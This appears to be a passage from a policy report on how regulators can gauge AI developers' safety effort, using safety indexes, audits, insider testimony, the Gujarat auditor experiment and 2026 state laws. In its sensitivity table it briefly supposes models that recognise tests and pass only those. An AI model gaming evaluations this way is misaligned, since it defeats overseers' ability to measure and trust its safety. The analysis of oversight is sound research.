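| Future of Life Institute | General safety practices | C+ (Anthropic) | D− (median) | F (Mistral) |
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% (median) | 8% (Cohere) |
| Wan and colleagues | Transparency | 95 out of 100 (IBM) | 41 (average) | 14 (xAI, Midjourney) |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues | Promises to the White House | 83% (OpenAI) | 53% (average) | 13% (Apple) |

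These grades are evidence of safety effort only to the extent that companies publish what they do. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and spent more time discussing their disclosures with the graders. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence of its work on disclosure, but not of the quality of its safety team.

A low score can also reflect either poor practice or poor disclosure. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Some may have protected them badly, but others may have kept quiet because describing their defences would help thieves. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index didn't answer the institute's survey. The institute says it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it "cannot independently verify" what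 companies claim.

Good framework scores are the clearest example of safety evidence that a careless developer could easily obtain. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision its peers had published for each criterion. A careless developer could copy those provisions in a few weeks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may overrate companies that make detailed commitments but follow through poorly, and underrate those that do good work but write little about it.

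Graders also rank companies differently, partly because they assess different things. On frameworks alone, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the graders had changed the questions and the set of companies, so the two averages can't be compared directly. It is better evidence of a decline when an individual company stops disclosing a particular fact. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

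Documents are most useful when an outsider can compare them with what happened. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Its draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version left those limits out. The AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold, and it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

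A broken promise is stronger evidence of low effort than a good framework is of high effort, because a company can easily copy a framework but may have to work hard to keep a promise. A changed promise is harder to judge. The company may have learned that its old threshold was badly chosen, or it may have been about to cross that threshold. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't easily tell which is true unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons.

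### What insiders can add

Employees can compare a company's documents with its work, so their testimony is valuable evidence of whether the two match. The clearest case so far is the leaked claim that OpenAI gave its superalignment team less computing power than it had promised. Such a claim is specific enough for an auditor to check against the computing logs.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is harder to interpret. He wrote 12 launch reports, so he was unusually well placed to compare them with the work behind them. But his complaint about a lack of care is a general judgement, as is the company's reply. Both could be true, since a company can improve its practices and still launch too quickly.

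A regulator could test the complaint by asking for the following dates for each of the 12 launches: when the company finished its safety tests, when Robinson's team finished the report, and when executives decided to launch. The evidence would support Robinson if the decision often came before the results, and OpenAI if executives had postponed several launches because of bad results.

An insider's testimony may be unreliable. Former employees may have a grievance or work for a competitor, and current employees may own shares in the company. Larger companies will also have more critics because they have more staff. Detail helps because someone who saw the work can name the test, the date and the people in the room, and an inspector can check them.

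Silence is much weaker evidence than criticism, particularly when people aren't free to speak. Suppose former employees publicly criticise 60% of careless developers and 15% of careful ones in a given year. Criticism is then four times as likely at a careless developer, and silence is about twice as likely at a careful one. If legal agreements stop four out of five critics from speaking, the figures fall to 12% and 3%. The ratio for criticism is still four, but silence is now only 1.1 times as likely at a careful developer.

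Employees may not be free to speak even if their company has a written whistleblowing policy. The AI Safety Index calls the quality scores of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says the company undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A regulator should read the agreements that departing staff have to sign before drawing any conclusion from employees' silence.

### Records worth demanding

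The best records are by-products of safety work, because a developer that did the work already has them. A developer could fake any of these records, so the table also suggests ways to make each one harder to fake.

| Record | How a developer could fake it | How to make the fake harder |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for safety | Label product training as safety work | Inspect a random sample of jobs and compare the totals with hardware records |
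| Staff time | Assign product engineers to the safety team on paper | Interview a sample of staff and look at what they produced |
| Dated test results, including failures | Run a test many times and keep the best result | Register each test before it starts |
| Faults found and repaired | Log trivial faults, or close serious ones without repairing them | Retest a sample with close variants of the original fault |
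| Launch decisions | Decide in conversation and write the reasons afterwards | File a fingerprint of the decision and its evidence before launch |
| Overruled objections | Discourage staff from writing them down, or record only minor ones | Ask staff privately, including those who have left |
| Changes to safety rules | Give the same vague reason for every change | Compare the date of each change with the latest test results |

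Near-miss logs also belong on the list, with the safeguards against under-reporting described earlier. The inspector should choose the samples, because a developer that knows which jobs or faults will be checked can prepare for those checks.

Records of launch decisions and overruled objections show how carefully a developer acted, which budgets and staff lists mostly don't. Suppose two developers each spend $50 million on safety, and at both companies an engineer warns that a filter is failing. One delays the launch for a week to fix it, and the other launches anyway without recording why. The first evidently took the warning more seriously, although both spent the same amount.

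The number of objections staff raised would be a poor signal of safety. If there were none, staff may have seen no problem or been afraid to mention one, and if there were many, staff may feel free to speak. The regulator should look at what happened to each serious objection, including who overruled it, on what evidence, and whether it proved correct.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that developers document how they trade off risks and why. It cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that companies could follow formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". An honest decision record would include the evidence both for and against launching.

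Such records could also help a court decide whether a developer was negligent. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. If an AI developer rejected a safeguard, a record of its estimated cost and benefit would let a court make the same comparison.

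### Does paperwork displace safety work?

A common objection to requiring records is that people filling in forms aren't looking for faults. The time lost depends on how much the regulator asks for. A forty-person safety team loses the equivalent of one person if each member spends an hour of a 40-hour week on records, and eight if each spends a day. Fixed requirements are harder on small developers, since 40 hours of paperwork a week would take up a quarter of a four-person team's time.

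The Canadian hospital's compliance system generated error reports and extra work for nurses, and it hid the fact that teams were skipping part of the checklist. The regulator would have learned more by asking for less documentation and sending someone to watch a few operations.

But the certification research is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that formal procedures generally take more from safety than they add. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that injuries fell by 20% at certified workplaces relative to matched ones. The weak results from Spain are a reason not to expect the same benefit everywhere.

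A regulator can reduce the burden on a company by accepting records in whatever form the company already keeps them. Computing systems log jobs automatically, and test software can save every result with its date. These records cost little and take almost no time from safety staff, while a long quarterly report written for the regulator costs a lot and is easier to embellish.

It can also ask staff which records they would keep if no regulator asked for them. Engineers need a fault log to fix faults, so they have their own reasons to keep it accurate. The nurses didn't need the compliance form to get through an operation, so they took less care to fill it in accurately.

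## Choosing who gathers and checks the evidence

The Canadian nurses ticked boxes on a form that nobody audited. Hiring an auditor might not have helped, because one who hopes to work for the hospital again also has a reason to report no problems. AI developers usually choose and pay the outsiders who test their models. A regulator needs to know how much this weakens the evidence and which arrangement would be better.

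### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to file a yearly audit of their smoke and waste water. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The rules include safeguards such as striking off auditors who file false reports. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

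Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They changed four things at about half of the plants, chosen at random.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000.
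- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and other particles from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings put only 41% within it. The auditors' readings also clustered just inside the limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range, so the clustering came from auditors making up numbers rather than from plants aiming just below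 the limit.

The table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows are calculated from the published figures, assuming that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by repeat measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of readings over the limit that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
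| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7.1 |

Under the old system, auditors were only 1.5 times as likely to pass a reading within the limit as one over it. Under the new system, they were about seven times as likely, although they measured the same pollutants by the same methods. For particles alone, the old system's ratio was about 1.1, so a pass was almost no evidence that particles were within the limit.

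False passes also weaken penalties. If a plant over the limit is fined $10 million only when its auditor reports the violation, the expected fine is $3.5 million when auditors pass 65% of violations and $8.6 million when they pass 14%.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring more honest people.

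Pollution at those plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, since it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded it tenfold. Better audits apparently changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely.

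The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. It depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, even though the reformed plants seem to have been getting cleaner. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

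### Who selects the auditor

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. There are reasons to let a developer choose its testers, since it knows which ones understand its systems and has to trust them with its secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside evaluators as a way to confirm that a developer's own tests work. A developer that wants this help should pick whoever is best at it.

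Letting developers choose their auditors is more of a problem when a licence or a fine depends on the result. Suppose every auditor passes 90% of careful developers, but strict auditors pass 10% of careless ones and lenient auditors pass 80%. If the regulator assigns strict and lenient auditors equally often, a careful developer is twice as likely to pass as a careless one. If every developer chooses a lenient auditor, a careful developer is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass.

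A regulator could spot this by checking whether auditors gain clients after lenient reports and lose them after critical ones. It should also ask developers to disclose every auditor they approached, including those they turned down after a preliminary conversation.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year, because few organisations can test a frontier model. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one from it, while letting the developer object to an auditor that also works for a competitor. The assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs.

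Auditors on the list would need to be independent in practice. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, an independence standard published by a group of evaluators, has an employment check that misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. A pending offer matters most of these, because the evaluator may lose it by writing an unfavourable report. But a ban on everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude many qualified people. A reasonable compromise would be a waiting period of a year or two between working for a developer and working as an evaluator, in either order.

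### Who pays

Developers can afford audits, and taxpayers may see no reason to cover the cost. But a small auditor that gets half its income from one developer has a strong financial reason not to offend it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

Developers can still provide the money without controlling who gets it. A regulator could charge each of them a levy and pay auditors from the pool, as in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would handle both accreditation and funding.

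An audit price too low to cover the work is a warning sign. If a red-team test takes 300 hours and a competent tester costs $200 an hour, labour alone costs $60,000. An auditor that charges $25,000 either has another source of money or is not doing all the work.

Paying more doesn't guarantee a better audit, however. Once the fee is fixed, an auditor profits most by doing as little as possible. Duflo and colleagues expect that auditors would have pocketed a higher fee, or passed some of it back to the plants, if nobody had checked their readings.

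### What access the auditor gets

Limiting access to a model protects trade secrets and users' data, and makes the model's weights less likely to leak. But a developer that controls access can also use it as a reward. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report to get access to the next model. Paying auditors from a common pool would not solve this, because they would still need the developer's permission to examine its models.

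Some outside researchers depend less on developers than others. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a reader worried about assessors' dependence on developers. A member of the research group Redwood agreed that this was concerning, but said that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" and would not threaten the group's existence. A regulator could use such groups, though they may know less about a private model than an auditor with full access.

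Developers' policies have also often discouraged researchers from testing models without an invitation, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that no major developer fully protected outside evaluators, and it recommends a safe harbour, a legal protection for research done in good faith.

The law could give official auditors a right to specified access, so that the developer can't grant it as a favour. The regulator should receive a list of every access request the developer refused or delayed, with the developer's reasons. If critical auditors wait months for data that friendly ones get in a week, the developer is probably using access to influence reports.

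### How somebody rechecks the results

Repeat measurements cost money and may delay a launch, but they let a regulator judge the auditor as well as the developer. Repeating a measurement should be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, while a second team can test the same version of a model, provided the developer has filed a digital fingerprint of it.

Honest results will still differ a little. As with the earlier comparison of two models, a single gap of 4 points between two samples of 100 test items could easily be chance, so it doesn't justify accusing anyone. But if an auditor's scores are on average 4 points too favourable across 50 such comparisons, the standard error is only about 0.6 points, and the auditor is almost certainly biased. Gujarat's bonus used averages in much the same way.

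Gujarat's 20% recheck rate would be too low for AI if the regulator rechecked whole audits. An auditor that falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, but an auditor with only two AI developers as clients could falsify both reports and face a 36% chance. The regulator would do better to recheck part of every audit. If an auditor files 200 results and invents 20 of them, repeating a random 20 of the 200 will include at least one invented result about 89% of the time.

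The regulator should look first at results just inside a limit. Suppose a licence requires a model to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with weapons, and most reported scores are between 95% and 96%. The auditors may be reporting false passes, or developers may be improving their models only until they pass. Repeat tests can show which is happening, as they did in Gujarat. With only about ten developers, the regulator may need to combine results from many tests to see a cluster.

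Some rechecks should be secret. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors would arrive, so they could have run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI developer could also tighten its filters during an audit. The second team can check for this by retesting through an ordinary customer account a few weeks later.

A regulator can also give an auditor a model with a known fault and check whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman on a contract of this kind, in which the person in charge changes something at random and pays the monitor according to whether it reports the change. In AI, this test measures the auditor's skill as well as its honesty, so a missed fault doesn't prove that the auditor lied.

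### What gets published

Publication lets buyers and insurers use the findings, and other researchers may notice mistakes. But attackers could use a complete report to learn how to break a model. The regulator should therefore get the full report, and the public should get a version without working attacks or genuine trade secrets. The auditor should write the public version, because a developer could remove anything embarrassing and call it a security risk.

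*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that confidentiality agreements should not prevent regulators from seeing an assessor's findings. Otherwise, regulators might never read even an excellent audit.

Missing reports are another sign of trouble. About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or said they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants under the old system were less likely to file. An AI regulator should publish the date each audit started, so everyone can see when a developer abandons one.

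### What the law requires in December 2026

Ziosi describes the New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as inspired by California's SB 53, but the three laws differ in how much they rely on outside auditors.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). These large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their use of outside evaluators. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, every frontier developer must also publish a report before releasing a new model, and may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Large developers send the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule (National Law Review). They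 have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Particle.news' *California Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Frontier AI Transparency Law*).

A developer covered by SB 53 must say what role outside evaluators played, but it doesn't have to hire any. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier draft with yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audits from the final law. ARI, an advocacy group, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems especially likely for the safety frameworks, since an official who reads only a developer's own account will notice only the most obvious failures to follow its framework.

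New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its critics want it to require assessments by qualified outsiders.

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers by law (MLex (2026)). But requiring audits is not enough. Gujarat had required them for more than a decade before Duflo and colleagues began their experiment, and the audits were nearly useless. How much Illinois learns from its audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone repeats their tests.

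California has since passed two laws, signed in September 2026, that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029. De Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, points out that no model is yet being audited under the laws.

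On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors inside major AI companies. Washenko reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. State officials could halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The bill is not yet law, and one of the proposals in Congress would override some state rules on audits.

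### Can auditors do the job?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supports outside assessment in principle. But its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change much about how employers behaved.

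CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build, and that experts don't agree on which risks matter most. This seriously limits how far the Gujarat results apply to AI. The auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure soot and needed only a reason to report it honestly. An honest AI auditor may still use a test that mostly measures capability rather than safety.

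Auditors can start with questions that have definite answers, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described, which version of the model it tested, and whether it reported all the results. They can check staffing and repair records in the same way.

Others doubt that auditors can keep up with developers. If a thorough audit takes 12 weeks and a developer releases a new model every six weeks, it will have released two more models by the time the report arrives. Permanent auditors inside the company, as in the Assure Act, could follow the work during training and have much of their report ready before launch. A regulator could also make the developer wait for the audit, though a long wait would delay safety improvements too.

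Auditors who spend years inside a company may adopt its views. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results partly counter this, because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Permanent AI auditors should probably rotate between developers every few years, even though each newcomer will need months to learn the systems.

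Discussing the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies in *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. The question is still fair, and repeat tests only partly answer it. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who rechecked the readings might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. A regulator can make such collusion harder by choosing a different team for each recheck and occasionally repeating a few tests itself.

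## Ranking and combining the signals

Even a regulator with honest auditors can't afford to check everything, so it has to decide which evidence to pay for first. To do that, it needs a common measure for every kind of evidence, and it will have to guess a good deal until someone collects better data.

### An illustrative ranking

The information score can serve as the common measure. It is easiest to calculate for evidence with two possible results, such as pass and fail. Reducing a detailed result to pass or fail loses information, but Holmstrom showed that a useful signal can generally be reduced in a way that keeps it useful. He suggested that this helps explain why simple two-part contracts are so common.

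Let pH be the chance of a good result at a careful developer, and pL the chance at a developer that makes one unit less effort. The method used earlier for accident records then gives

information score = (pH − pL)² / (pH(1 − pH))

If 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones have records that pass an inspection, the score for verified records is 0.5² / (0.8 × 0.2), or 1.56. All the percentages in the table are illustrative guesses. The table has six rows because the fifth kind of evidence, written material, is split into verified records and self-reported documents.

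| Good result | Careful (pH) | Careless (pL) | Information score | Likelihood ratio of a good result | Likelihood ratio of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified records in order | 80% | 30% | 1.56 | 2.67 | 0.29 |
| Model holds off a red team | 60% | 20% | 0.67 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Evaluation passed | 95% | 85% | 0.21 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| Clean interpretability audit | 70% | 50% | 0.19 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
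| Self-reported documents in order | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| No serious incident in a year | 99% | 97% | 0.04 | 1.02 | 0.33 |

Under the earlier formula for extra pay, a regulator would pay a developer about 39 times as much to compensate for risk if it relied only on a year without a serious incident instead of only on verified records. The gap between treatment records and deaths was about as large in Mant and Hicks's hospital example.

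### Which positions are firm

Nobody has measured these percentages. The next table changes the guesses for one signal at a time and leaves the other five unchanged.

| Signal | Changed assumption | New pH and pL | New score | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified records | Auditor passes 14% of bad records | 83%, 40% | 1.30 | 1st |
| Verified records | Auditor passes 65% of bad records | 93%, 76% | 0.47 | 2nd |
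| Red team | Search lasts 2 hours instead of 10 | 90%, 72% | 0.36 | 2nd |
| Red team | Search lasts 40 hours | 13%, 0.2% | 0.15 | 4th |
| Evaluation | Regulator adjusts for capability | 95%, 74% | 0.89 | 2nd |
| Evaluation | Models recognise 90% of tests and pass those | 99.5%, 98.5% | 0.02 | 6th |
| Interpretability audit | Earlier worked example | 80%, 70% | 0.06 | 4th |
| Self-reported documents | More careless developers don't bother | 95%, 80% | 0.47 | 3rd |
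| No serious incident | Yearly risk is 5% without care | 99%, 95% | 0.16 | 5th |

The two rows for verified records use the error rates of Gujarat's pollution auditors, the first from after the reform and the second from before it. Records stay in first place if their auditors are about as reliable as Gujarat's were after the reform, but rank below the red team if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

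The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so "holds off a red team" has to mean surviving a search of fixed length. If testers find flaws at a steady average rate, the original guesses fit a 10-hour search in which a careful developer's model takes about 20 hours to break on average and a careless developer's takes about 6. That roughly threefold gap is much smaller than the 40-fold gap the institute found between two real models. Most models would survive a 2-hour search and few would survive a 40-hour one, so both lengths separate careful developers from careless ones less well than 10 hours does.

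The evaluation's rank is the least certain. The favourable row assumes that scores are normally distributed and that capability explains 62% of their variation, as on MT-Bench. If capability explained 11%, as on the discrimination benchmark Discrim-Eval, adjusting for it would raise the score only to 0.25.

The choice of scoring method adds further doubt. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split five safety benchmarks into questions and scoring methods, and ran all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Changing the scoring method typically changed the share of a model's answers rated unsafe more than changing the questions did, although they call this result suggestive. For one benchmark's questions, its own scoring method rated 97% of answers unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated about 12% unsafe.

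The highest- and lowest-ranked models mostly kept their ranks in all the combinations that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, but one mid-ranked model, trained for finance, moved across nine places. Evaluations may therefore be good enough to identify the worst models even if they can't reliably rank the rest.

The original guesses for interpretability audits look generous. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier, they would be right only if 40% of careful developers' models and 80% of careless developers' models had hidden flaws, twice the rates in the earlier example.

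Self-reported documents might be more informative today than the first table suggests, because some companies still don't produce them. The Future of Life Institute told four of the nine companies in its index to publish a full safety framework. But the difference between companies would probably shrink once they were rewarded for having a framework, and even now having one is only a rough guide to a company's overall score. xAI has a framework and scored 0.65 out of 4.3, while Z.ai scored 0.88 without one.

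Survey answers are just as easy to produce. Z.ai told the institute that it had all five emergency measures on a checklist, including a live drill in the past year. That may be true, but a company without those measures could have given the same answers.

### Other ways to rank

Ranking the signals by a different measure changes their order only slightly. Demougin and Fluet recommend a contract that pays a bonus only for the most favourable result, so a signal's value depends on how much more often careful developers get that result. For a yes-or-no signal, their measure is (pH − pL)/pH.

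Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study a principal with many independent readings of the same signal and an agent that dislikes risk. As the readings accumulate, the extra cost of not seeing effort falls exponentially. The rate of the fall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no signal it is

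pL · ln(pL/pH) + (1 − pL) · ln((1 − pL)/(1 − pH))

This ranking doesn't depend on exactly how much the agent dislikes risk or what its effort costs.

| Signal | Information score | Frick and colleagues' measure | Demougin and Fluet's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified records | 1.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Red team | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Evaluation | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Interpretability audit | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
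| Self-reported documents | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| No serious incident | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The audit overtakes the evaluation on both alternative measures, and the red team narrowly overtakes the records on one. The same two signals stay on top, and the bottom two keep their ranks.

A regulator should still make two exceptions to this order. It should give a clean interpretability audit little more weight than a self-reported document until larger blind tests establish the tools' error rates.

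Incident reports should also count for much more once a developer has had an incident. If careful developers repair the cause 95% of the time and careless ones 60%, as assumed earlier, and an unrepaired cause leads to another incident half the time, then 97.5% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones avoid a repeat. Avoiding a repeat then has an information score of 1.26, second only to verified records.

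The best ranking of the signals may also differ between developers. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) models a principal who pays for information and decides how to assess each task according to how tempted the agent is to neglect it. A developer under pressure to launch quickly may be most tempted to cut testing time, so dated test records would be more useful than staff lists for assessing that developer.

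### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is as likely to be careful as careless. Good records multiply the odds that it is careful by 2.67, and holding off a red team multiplies them by 3. If the two results are independent at each level of effort, together they raise the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

But the records might just be the developer's log of that same red-team test, in which case they add nothing once the regulator knows that the model withstood it. The odds that the developer was careful are then only 3 to 1, or 75%. A regulator that counted both the test and the log would put the chance of carelessness at 11% when it is 25%.

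When signals overlap, most do so only partly. Suppose that, among developers whose models withstand red-teaming, 90% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones have good records. A good record then multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by 1.5 instead of 2.67, and the combined odds are 4.5 to 1.

To measure an overlap, the regulator has to compare developers that make about the same effort. Effort improves both records and robustness, so across all developers, good records and robust models will tend to go together even if they are independent at each level of effort.

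Evaluations often overlap. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, and noted that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, so a second fraud benchmark may mostly repeat the first. The rankings were not similar for privacy or hate, which suggests that a second privacy benchmark may measure something different.

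Automated judges can also miss the same harmful replies. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten replies that people had labelled harmful but an automated judge had confidently passed. New judges from OpenAI and Anthropic and an older OpenAI judge each caught only one of the ten, and all three caught the same one. If their catches had been independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 100. Ten replies are a small sample, but a regulator shouldn't treat approval from three such judges as three independent pieces of evidence.

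As a simple precaution, the regulator can group evidence that comes from the same test, staff or automated judge, use only the strongest item in each group, and multiply likelihood ratios only across groups. This will sometimes discard useful information, but it avoids the larger error of counting a developer's description of one good result as a second good result.

The regulator also has to decide how many good results to require. Under Demougin and Fluet's contract, only a developer that passed every check would get a bonus. If the checks are records and a red team whose results are independent, 48% of careful developers and 6% of careless ones would qualify. If one good result were enough, 92% of careful developers and 44% of careless ones would.

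Frick and colleagues favour the lenient approach when the principal has a lot of evidence and the agent dislikes risk, because wrongly failing careful agents is then the main source of waste. They cite a survey of companies that pay bonuses, in which the most common answer was that at least 75% of workers got one. An AI regulator has far less evidence than their result requires, so it can't rely on leniency to catch most careless developers.

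### Buying costly evidence sparingly

Verified records come first in the table, but inspecting them is expensive. Holmstrom suggested that the principal could save money by looking for further evidence only after a bad result, or by deciding at random whether to look.

Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and a developer that fails it is fined $20 million. The table is based on the original percentages and the assumption that evaluations and inspections are independent at each level of effort.

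| Rule | Chance of inspection if careful | Chance of inspection if careless | Average fine if careful | Average fine if careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine every failed evaluation | 0% | 0% | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Inspect after a failed evaluation, and fine only if the records are bad too | 5% | 15% | $0.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Inspect 20% of developers at random, and fine if the records are bad | 20% | 20% | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |

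Care saves a developer about $2 million under all three rules. The triggered inspections cut a careful developer's average fine by four fifths compared with fining every failed evaluation. They cost the regulator an average of $50,000 for a careful developer and $150,000 for a careless one, compared with $200,000 for random inspections.

Triggered inspections have a weakness if developers can tune their models to the evaluation. A careless developer that got its failure rate down to 5% would pay an average of $0.7 million under the second rule, but would still pay $2.8 million under the third. A regulator should therefore keep some random inspections even if triggered ones are cheaper.

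Inspecting only a fifth of developers cuts the information score of records to a fifth, from 1.56 to 0.31. That is still higher than the evaluation's score before any adjustment for capability. Holmstrom noted that random checks work particularly well when they are precise. If a check revealed effort exactly and there were no limit on penalties, even a tiny chance of a check would be enough to deter neglect. But if a developer has $100 million and can save $10 million by neglecting safety, even a perfect check would have to happen at least 10% of the time.

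An inspector can also save money by ending an inspection early. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) consider a principal that can keep buying independent signals at a constant price. The principal's best plan is to stop when the evidence reaches an upper or lower limit. For example, an inspector might start with even odds and stop at 10 to 1 in either direction. If each sampled record had the same likelihood ratios as the whole set in the first table, the inspection would end after three good samples in a row or two bad ones in a row.

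Checks may also need to change over time. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), the best way to sustain effort is to look for bad news that ends the relationship immediately, and to make such news more precise and less frequent over time. An AI regulator might start with quick monthly checks and move to rarer, more thorough ones later. It should return to frequent checks if the developer replaces its safety leadership or changes how it decides on launches, because the earlier checks would no longer describe the same organisation.

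### Estimating the inputs

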